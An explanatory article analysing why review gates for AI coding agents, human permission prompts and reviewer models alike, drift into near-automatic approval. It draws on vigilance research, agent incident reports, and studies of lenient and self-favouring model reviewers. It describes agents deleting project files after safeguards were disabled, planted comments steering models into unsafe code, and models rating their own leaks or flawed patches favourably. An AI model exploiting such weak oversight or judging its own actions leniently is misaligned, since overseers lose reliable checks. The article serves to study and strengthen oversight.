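# Why AI review gates in agentic pipelines decay into automatic approval

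## What a review gate does and how to tell whether it works

A review gate is a step in a workflow where an action, plan or change needs approval before it takes effect. Engineers add these gates to pipelines that use AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, for example to read files, run commands or send network requests. The approver may be a person or another model. A gate is useful only for the items it stops, since an approver who accepts everything just adds delay.

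Many gates accept nearly everything. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests to run a single action. A high approval rate alone is poor evidence that a gate has decayed, though it is often read that way. Decay is a change over time, in which approvers start out checking requests and end up approving them without checking. Some gates with high approval rates were lenient from the first day, others receive mostly good work, and a few are too strict.

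### The gates a coding agent meets

When a developer asks a coding agent to rework a web application's login code, the agent can first read the existing code and write a plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent in Claude Code's plan mode can explore the project but normally cannot edit the source until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed under automated checks, approve it but look at each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning. Plan approval is one early decision about a document that a person can read in full.

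Once the agent starts work, the user begins to see permission prompts, which are requests to allow one action, such as running a command. In Manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15. They note that a single request to refactor an authentication module can lead to dozens of prompts.

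Few systems send every action to a person for review. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a three-stage gate in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules pass low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. The share of bad actions among those the person reviews therefore depends heavily on the rules.

A reviewer agent is a language model that takes a person's place in judging another agent's work and approves it or sends it back. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes one for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses it can reach, and it must request approval to go outside. A separate reviewer agent reads a compact transcript and the exact request, then approves or denies it and explains why. After a denial, Codex must find a materially safer route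 or stop and ask the user, and three denials in a row end the turn. Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic began making the default in August 2026, also has a second model review actions in place of the user.

Once the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for review before it is merged into the shared codebase. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, a reviewer can comment, approve or request changes, and administrators can require approvals before a merge, according to GitHub's documentation. If a developer asked GitHub's own agent, Copilot, to write the pull request, that developer's approval does not count toward the required number, so someone else must approve it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can also let Copilot submit approvals that count, though the setting is off by default.

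Human code review leaves a tidier record than the other gates, but the record can mislead. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines merges at a fintech startup where Manji is technical lead. Over two weeks in October, 263 changes entered the main codebase, all satisfying a rule that someone other than the author must approve. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an agent session using the lead's account, and GitHub recorded it as an ordinary approval by the lead. No surviving record shows whether the lead or the agent decided, and Manji does not conclude that nobody looked at those changes. Shortly afterwards, an engineer approved two pull requests on condition that a fix go in first, but both merged without the fix because GitHub has no conditional approval option.

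Results from one gate may not carry over to another, even within the same product. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve almost every permission prompt but reject 39% of its plans.

### Four rates and a formula

Here, a bad item is one that a well-informed approver should reject, such as a command that deletes the wrong data or a code change with a serious defect. Four quantities describe a gate and the work that reaches it.

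- The base rate, *b*, is the share of submitted items that are bad.
- The catch rate, *c*, is the share of bad items that the gate rejects.
- The false rejection rate, *f*, is the share of good items that the gate rejects.
- The approval rate is the share of all submitted items that the gate approves.

Bad items that the gate rejects make up *bc* of everything submitted. Good items that it rejects make up (1 − *b*)*f*. Whatever is left goes through, so:

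approval rate = 1 − [*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*]

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation with different symbols. It adds the good items a model judge passes to the bad items it misses.

Now take two gates that each receive 1,000 items, of which 30 are bad.

| | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad items rejected, of 30 | 27 | 4 |
| Good items rejected, of 970 | 3 | 26 |
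| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 13% |
| False rejection rate | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Bad items among those approved | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Both gates reject 30 items and approve 970, so you could not tell them apart from a log of approvals. Gate A removes nine tenths of the bad items. The work entering Gate B is 3% bad and the work it approves is 2.7% bad, barely better than with no gate. Nine in ten of Gate A's rejections are correct, whereas an agent or developer has good reason to ignore a rejection from Gate B.

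The formula also shows why the approval rate reveals so little about the catch rate. If 3% of items are bad, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only three percentage points. When bad items are rare, the approval rate mostly measures how seldom the gate rejects good work.

The approval rate becomes informative once someone knows the base rate and the base rate is high. The catch rate can't exceed the share of items rejected divided by the base rate. For Gates A and B that ceiling is 100%, so the approval rate doesn't rule out any catch rate. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had one model attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, of which it got 48 wrong, and gave the same solutions to three reviewer models. The weakest reviewer approved 98 solutions, so its catch rate could be at most about 4%, which is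 what Tanveer measured. A stronger reviewer from a different developer approved 72, with a catch rate of 56% and a false rejection rate of 2%. The solving model approved only 41 of its own answers, catching 85% of the wrong ones but also rejecting 35% of the right ones. A lower approval rate therefore doesn't prove that a gate is better.

The choice of which items count as submitted can distort all of these rates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use of Codex with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and never reached the reviewer agent. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. The approval rate is 99.0% at the gate, or 99.93% if the unreviewed actions also count as submitted and approved.

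It also matters how the gate treats an item that gets no clear verdict. Tanveer's pipeline treats an unreadable review as an acceptance, and 16% of the stronger reviewer's responses were unreadable. On GitHub, by contrast, many reviews only comment, and these don't count as approvals. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. Among their earliest reviews, 28% approved the change, 11% requested changes, and about 61% did neither, so the 28% approval rate does not mean that reviewers rejected the other 72%.

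### Decay, constant leniency and deserved approval

A gate has decayed if its catch rate has fallen over time. Anthropic reports evidence of this for permission prompts. It paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They missed about 83% even early on, so most of this gate's weakness was present before that drop.

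Constant leniency is a catch rate that is low from the start and not a result of fatigue. Jain and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge whether feedback on students' programs was valid, and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid. This bias is easy to overlook in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and caught 25% of the invalid would be right on roughly 91% of items, while one that approved everything would be right on about 92.5%.

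Approval is deserved when a gate approves nearly everything because nearly everything is good, and would still stop most of what is bad. OpenAI's reviewer agent looks like an example. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, yet denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped what its user wanted. Synthetic cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, so the share of bad requests it stops in real use could well be lower. Still, a gate that had lapsed into automatic approval could not have denied 90.3% of the synthetic cases.

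Tracking the approval rate over time does not show whether a gate works either. Suppose Gate A's approval rate rises from 97% to 98.8%. The agent may have improved, so that only 10 items in 1,000 are now bad and the gate still catches nine of them. Or 30 may still be bad, and the gate now catches nine where it used to catch 27. If the gate also rejects three good items in each case, it approves 988 items both times, but it lets through one bad item in the first case and 21 in the second. Yu and colleagues observed a similar rise, with reviewers approving more agent code as they gained experience, and they acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code had improved.

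A long run of approvals also doesn't reveal what the approver was thinking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), in discussing how firms should describe their agents' autonomy, points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent that supposedly needs human consent is in effect acting on its own. It lists several kinds of evidence besides the rejection rate that a gate works: how long approvers take, how often they edit proposals, the quality of a sample of their reviews, and whether they notice incorrect proposals that testers have inserted and blocked from taking effect. Only this last test measures the catch rate directly.

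### Opposite names for the same errors

Researchers who do measure both kinds of error often give them opposite names. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* treats a dangerous action as the positive case, so a "false negative" is a dangerous action that the classifier lets through, and a "false positive" is a harmless action that it blocks. Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) treats correct code as the positive case, so a "false negative" is a correct program that the model rejects, and a "false positive" is a buggy program that it accepts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) uses the terms "hit" and "false alarm" from signal detection theory. The terms convert as follows.

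| Source | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 − false-negative rate | false-positive rate |
| Jin and Chen | 1 − false-positive rate | false-negative rate |
| Jain and colleagues | true negative rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| Tanveer | recall | false-rejection rate |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | hit rate | false-alarm rate |

Mixing up the conventions can reverse a conclusion. Anthropic gives a false-negative rate of 17% on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, which is a catch rate of 83%. Jin and Chen give a false-negative rate of 26.2% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on a benchmark of short programming tasks, but their figure is the share of correct programs that the model wrongly rejected. Its catch rate was near 98%, so as a gate it would be too strict. A reader who applied Anthropic's definition would instead think that it let through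 a quarter of the buggy programs. The following sections convert all such figures to catch rates and false rejection rates.

### Four explanations for near-total approval

Researchers and vendors offer four main explanations for gates that approve nearly everything. The first is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar requests stop examining them closely. The second is that language models used as reviewers lean towards approval from their first verdict, and recognise good work far more reliably than they catch bad work. The third is that workflows reward speed, because a rejection holds up the task while agents produce more code than people can thoroughly check. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) expect the gap between code output and review capacity to widen. The fourth is that the work usually deserves approval,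 in which case a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all of it.

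## The case that human attention wears out

Someone who has approved fifty harmless commands has learned that reading each permission prompt interrupts other work for a few seconds, and that skipping it would have done no harm. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and a proper reading takes ten seconds. The user then spends nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command, almost all of it on requests to list files or run tests. People get quicker with each approval until they click before they have read anything, though few of them decide to stop checking.

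"Approval fatigue" is a loose name for several effects that psychologists have studied separately, mostly in settings far from software. These effects set in at different speeds and respond to different remedies, so it matters which of them occur at a permission prompt.

### Vigilance and rare targets

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators looking for submarines missed more signals the longer they had been on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. His participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank face every second, and reported when it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or in 1% of its movements. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Research Council chapter, accuracy fell by about 10 percent after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour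 session. Shalev notes in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that a 30-minute break restored performance completely. Warning participants to expect more signals during a supposedly dangerous period made no difference.

Unlike a signal on a radar screen, a permission prompt can't be missed by looking away, because the agent waits for an answer. That should help, but observers also do worse when harmless events arrive faster, even if the proportion of real signals stays the same, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. A coding agent can ask for permission dozens of times in one task.

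Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch for them. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute through 75 years of experiments. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, demand stronger evidence before reporting one, or stop paying attention for a stretch and report nothing. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, point to recent work in which higher demands for evidence and lapses of attention both predicted the decline, while a reduced ability to tell signals from the background did not reliably predict it. At a review gate, an approver who has come to demand more evidence before objecting is still reading and should still stop a command that wipes a disk, but one whose attention has lapsed will let it through.

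Even a fresh observer misses things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* builds on a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the searches contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers demanded much stronger evidence before reporting one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professional radiologists and security screeners were as prone to this as novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, a common sign of publication bias, so the true average may be lower.

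Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Users of a coding agent get roughly similar feedback, since nearly every command they approve finishes without visible trouble. Their feedback is less reliable, though, because a command can leak a password and still appear to finish normally.

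Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most missed rare targets to wandering attention rather than to the threshold. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they gave 60 people searches in which the target appeared either 10% or 50% of the time.

The effect also appears in clinical practice. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to a hospital's routine breast cancer screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed a much higher share of those cancers than in a separate session where half the cases were positive. Some kinds of target can be even rarer than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted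 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who is somewhat prepared for an agent to delete the wrong folder may be unprepared for a rarer error, such as publishing a private file.

### Automation bias, complacency and habituation

Mackworth's participants had to judge the pointer themselves, but a permission prompt comes from a system that has already chosen a command, and reviewers can easily treat that choice as a recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on this kind of deference in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias means accepting the system's output without checking it enough, which leads people to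 act on bad advice and overlook problems the system doesn't flag.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. Practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. If the same holds for coding agents, a company gains little by telling its engineers to read prompts carefully, and it can't assume that a second approver will catch what the first one misses. A developer who starts an agent and turns to other work also creates the conditions in which complacency appears.

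Habituation means that people respond less to something they have seen many times. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated security warnings (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply at the second exposure and kept falling. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed users for three weeks as they received permission warnings (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). By the end, users heeded the warnings much less, though compliance fell more slowly among those whose warnings changed in appearance. BYU Marriott School of Business' summary of the study, *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), puts the benefit of the varied warnings at 20 percent.

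A half-hour break restored Mackworth's observers, but people in the warning study had every night off and still paid less attention as the weeks passed. A developer could therefore start the morning alert and already be in the habit of approving.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 coding sessions

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment examined the question with an actual coding agent. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed. The company hired 1,053 professionals as testers through a research vendor to work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

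The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
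| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. Adding a tester's verdict to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, so in this experiment a person clicking through prompts was of very little use even as a second check.

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as it would if they were tiring, while auto mode's stayed flat. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people and can't show whether any one person declined. Anthropic does not say in its post whether it randomised the position of the swap. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts before the swap may have differed from the others from the start, perhaps because they clicked faster or had tasks that generated more routine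 requests. Anthropic also doesn't report how many testers were in each group, so it is hard to know how precise the 5% is.

Fatigue within a session can't explain why the testers did so badly from the start. Many probably never read the command. They may have brought a habit of approving from earlier work, or been absorbed in the coding task. Others may have read it and failed to recognise the danger. A comparison group that judged the same commands outside a coding session would have helped to separate these explanations, but Anthropic doesn't describe one. It seems unlikely that the testers simply wanted more evidence before rejecting a command, because a clearly dangerous command should meet even a demanding standard.

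The post gives no false rejection rate for the testers either. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If testers rejected harmless prompts about that often, late in a session they were barely more likely to reject a dangerous command than a harmless one. Auto mode's result is also hard to interpret without a false rejection rate, since a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

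The testers also were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command put none of their files at risk. That probably lowered their catch rate, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have raised it. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome too, since it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The post does not include the commands that the testers saw. But even if developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss 59%.

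Anthropic conceded in an earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does examine every action. The experiment measured how a large group of testers behaved on average, not what an attentive person could catch.

### How people treat permission prompts in ordinary use

Approval rates in everyday use are consistent with the experiment. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in its earlier post. Anthropic reads the later figure as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate may have risen because the agent improved between the two posts, or because a different mix of people was answering the prompts. A general reluctance to say no can't explain the high approval rate, because the same users reject 39% of the agent's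 plans.

Many users have set up Claude Code to skip the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

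Anthropic adds that 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure is harder to interpret because it groups users who clicked "don't ask again" once, for a test command, with users who turned off every check.

These habits also affect how to read the 97% approval rate, which excludes commands that an allow rule lets through without a prompt. If users mostly write rules for commands they would always accept, the remaining prompts should be for more doubtful commands, and users should reject them more often. Instead, they reject very few. Users may have stopped reading the remaining prompts, or their rules may be so broad that they remove doubtful commands along with harmless ones.

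Allow rules don't by themselves prove that attention has worn out, since a developer working in a disposable test environment may have good reason to let an agent run anything. A rule becomes a problem when it stays in place after the reason for it no longer applies, because the developer no longer has a prompt to notice.

### Prompts that an alert reader could not judge

Public accounts of agents damaging or leaking files give a better idea of what goes wrong after people stop checking. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub issues. Confirmed harm appeared in 158 of them, and the others demonstrated a possible attack or described a flaw that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the whole set, and then reviewed its output.

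Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions through automatically, often by turning on "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs everything without asking. They attribute this to fatigue, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave too little information for anyone to judge the action. Some reports fell into both groups.

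A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run. Approving a prompt to build a project can likewise run a hidden script from one of the project's outside packages, and that script might read the user's login credentials. Even a well-rested person who studied either prompt for a minute would see nothing wrong with it, because the prompt doesn't show which files the command will read or change.

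This limits the fatigue explanation. Rest and shorter sessions may help someone who has stopped reading, but they won't help someone who has read the prompt and learned nothing from it. Uninformative prompts also give people another reason to stop reading, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that prompts which are both excessive and uninformative drive users to allow everything. Anthropic's testers are a partial exception, because the dangerous text was there for them to read.

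Prompts can also lead users to turn off other safeguards. Some agents run commands in a sandbox and, when one fails, ask to rerun it outside the sandbox. According to Zhong and colleagues, repeated requests push users to turn the sandbox off altogether. A user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

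The reports can't show how often any of this happens, because people post about lost files but rarely about the bad command they noticed and refused. Where users had turned prompts off, there was also no new decision for a tired person to get wrong. These cases are better evidence that people escape frequent prompts than that they answer them badly. Zhong and colleagues also have a remedy to offer, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and their diagnosis leads naturally to it. Users also don't bear most of the blame in their count. Model mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding software, such as filters that an agent could get around, contributed to 218.

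### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

The people discussed so far could judge a command if they read it and it contained enough information. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that extended use of agents gradually weakens people's ability to judge.

The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work, so the operator is least prepared when something unusual goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to a developer who hands most coding to an agent. The developer writes less code and investigates fewer faults, but must still judge whether the agent's next step is sensible. Newcomers may be worse off, since they might never acquire the skill.

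Mitchell and colleagues partly blame the design of agents. A user has to pursue their own goal while authorising actions, following a multi-step plan and anticipating what might go wrong. The agent produces reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can examine them. Developers cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Each shortcut saves effort and is often right, but it gives the developer less practice at finding the faults that tests miss.

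One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. They argue that better explanations would help only partly, because people seldom study them closely and may trust a wrong action more when it comes with a fluent explanation.

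The evidence for lasting loss of skill is thinner than the evidence for lapses of attention. In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of many kinds of automation, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence falls far short of showing that a programmer who has used agents for a year recognises fewer dangerous commands than before. Anthropic's experiment can't answer the question either, because it covered single sessions. A better test would follow the same developers for months and have them judge comparable commands at intervals, when they were rested and had no other task.

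Mitchell and colleagues also describe how a tired approver could make the agent worse. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on their approvals would favour agents that produce confident, skimmable plans, which would make careless approval easier still. This could happen without anyone intending it, if a developer counts approvals as evidence of good work when the people giving them have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show it operating in a deployed agent.

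## The case that model reviewers lean towards approval

Replacing people with reviewer agents should prevent approval fatigue, because a language model doesn't get tired and reviewing a command doesn't pull it away from other work. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode's catch rate held steady through a session. But a steady catch rate can still be low, and a model that approves most bad work from its first verdict is no more effective than a tired person.

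A gate that leans towards approval from the start may be harder to spot than one that decays. Its approval rate doesn't drift upwards, so a team watching for decay sees nothing unusual, and a reviewer agent can give a fluent reason for every approval. If a company uses the same model at all its gates, each gate will be lenient in the same way.

### Fourteen judges of feedback on student code

Jain and colleagues measured this leniency in October 2025, using 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. One model wrote feedback on each program, and another judged whether each piece was valid. Feedback counted as invalid if it suggested something wrong or referred to code that the program didn't contain. The judge received the assignment, the student's code, a corrected version and the test results, and had to write an analysis before giving its verdict.

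The 14 judges were five OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, three Claude models from the 3 and 3.5 generations, four Gemini 1.5 and 2.5 models, Qwen Coder Plus and DeepSeek 2.5. Human experts had labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of these models and found 453 invalid. Most judges missed over three quarters of the invalid pieces, and their mistakes overlapped. About 26% of the invalid pieces got past all 14 judges, and only 2% were caught by every judge.

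Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest catch rate, 53.5%, and also the highest false rejection rate, 16.2%. It would have ranked below a judge that approved everything on overall accuracy. The table applies each judge's rates to the experts' counts, as if every judge had labelled every piece.

| | Valid feedback accepted, of 5,520 | Invalid feedback caught, of 453 | Overall accuracy |
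|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 5,520 | 0 | 92.4% |
| Accepts 96% of valid, catches 25% of invalid | 5,299 | 113 | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4,626 | 242 | 81.5% |

There are about 12 valid pieces of feedback for each invalid one, so raising the false rejection rate by one percentage point lowers accuracy about as much as raising the catch rate by 12 points increases it. Accuracy therefore favours whichever judge rejects the least. Averaging the share of valid feedback accepted and the share of invalid feedback caught reverses the order. Approving everything then scores 50%, the typical judge 60.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 69%. Nearly four in five of Gemini's rejections would still be of valid feedback, so it would not be a good gate.

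The quality of advice to a student is harder to judge objectively than whether code passes its tests, and Jain and colleagues leave other kinds of work to later research. Their prompt may also have encouraged deference by presenting the feedback as a teaching assistant's, although it warned that some might be invalid.

### Newer models that name a defect and approve anyway

Newer models have replaced all 14 judges, and the closest studies of their successors use different tasks. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models would reject definitions to which researchers had added mistakes. When the mistake was structural, most models rejected at least 87% of the faulty definitions, but Claude Opus 4.6 rejected only 48.4%. In its reasoning, it often identified exactly what was missing but still judged the definition acceptable.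 Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the same developer, clearly outperformed it.

Code review shows the same pattern. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (November 2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of them, accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in its reviews of 16 of them. A developer who read those 16 reviews could still have caught the defects, but an automated pipeline that reads only the verdict would have merged the patches.

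In these cases the model found the fault but did not reject the work because of it. A more capable model might find more faults and still approve the work. The reviewer may need a clearer rule about which faults should block approval, or the pipeline may need to act on the reviewer's findings as well as its verdict.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on the models that grade answers during training, concludes that these models lean towards acceptance but gives exceptions. One language model checking answers to mathematics problems caught 66.4% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a model built to score mathematical answers, caught 98% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

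Models lean towards rejection instead when they write a program to do the checking. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, to write programs that verify an agent's work. Every model's programs rejected valid work more often than they accepted invalid work. Perhaps a program that tests for one exact result rejects different but equally valid ones, whereas a model writing a review can justify an exception. Whatever the reason, leniency depends partly on how a pipeline obtains the verdict.

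### A model judging its own earlier action

Jain and colleagues showed each judge the feedback as somebody else's work. Coding agents, however, are often asked to review a patch in the same conversation in which they wrote it, because a follow-up question is easy to add and avoids processing the text again. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the verdict and reported results for ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

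The experiment kept the action the same and changed where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the user's message presented the action in a fresh context. In the second version, the action appeared in the model's own previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model produced the action and rated it in the same response. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. It differs from a preference for work by models from the same developer, because here the action doesn't change.

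In one experiment, models wrote patches for problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. Khullar and colleagues compared the ratings with the test results using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 means the ratings separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

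When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh context, it scored 0.99 at ranking passing patches above failing ones. At that score, it would misrank about 1 in 100 random pairs of a passing and a failing patch. The score fell to 0.92 (about 8 in 100) when the patch appeared in its previous turn, and to 0.89 (about 11 in 100) when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. It fell mostly because ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. A gate that approves every patch above a fixed rating would therefore let more failing patches through.

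The effect on approvals was larger in a security test. Khullar and colleagues planted code comments with instructions, supposedly from a maintainer, to write unsafe code, such as a database query open to attack. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, so a good reviewer should have rejected them all. In one setting, presenting the patch as the model's own made approval five times more likely. That ratio alone doesn't show how many unsafe patches the reviewer caught. Approvals could have risen from 2% to 10%, which would leave a fairly strict gate, or from 15% to 75%.

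In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but zero when the leak appeared as the model's own action. Reversals in the other direction, with the higher rating given to the model's own action, were five to ten times less common.

Telling the model who had written a patch made little difference. When it saw an insecure patch in a fresh context, its average rating usually changed by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no one as the author. The bias was also much weaker when the researchers inserted another model's patch into the reviewer's earlier turn. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the conversation presented them as its own. A developer who tests a reviewer on a fixed set of other models' patches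 could therefore miss the bias.

When Khullar and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating the security of its own code, its bias didn't consistently shrink either. Their tests used short exchanges and mostly single actions, so they don't measure how large the bias becomes when an agent works for hours.

In Tanveer's experiment with olympiad problems, the solving model rejected 35% of its own correct answers, which seems to contradict these results. But the review step presented the problem and the solution as material to check, which is closer to the baseline in Khullar and colleagues' study than to a follow-up question. This suggests that a model can judge its own work harshly when the conversation doesn't present the work as its own.

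### Does training make reviewers agreeable?

The most common explanation for lenient reviewers is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and people often prefer the answer that agrees with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which this training makes a model more agreeable if agreeable answers are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards.

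*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, by running three sycophancy tests on the copies their developers had released after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to follow instructions, but before any preference training, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Later training still mattered in some cases. OLMo 3, for example, agreed with users' opinions 79.6% of the time after learning to follow instructions and 93.5% in its final version.

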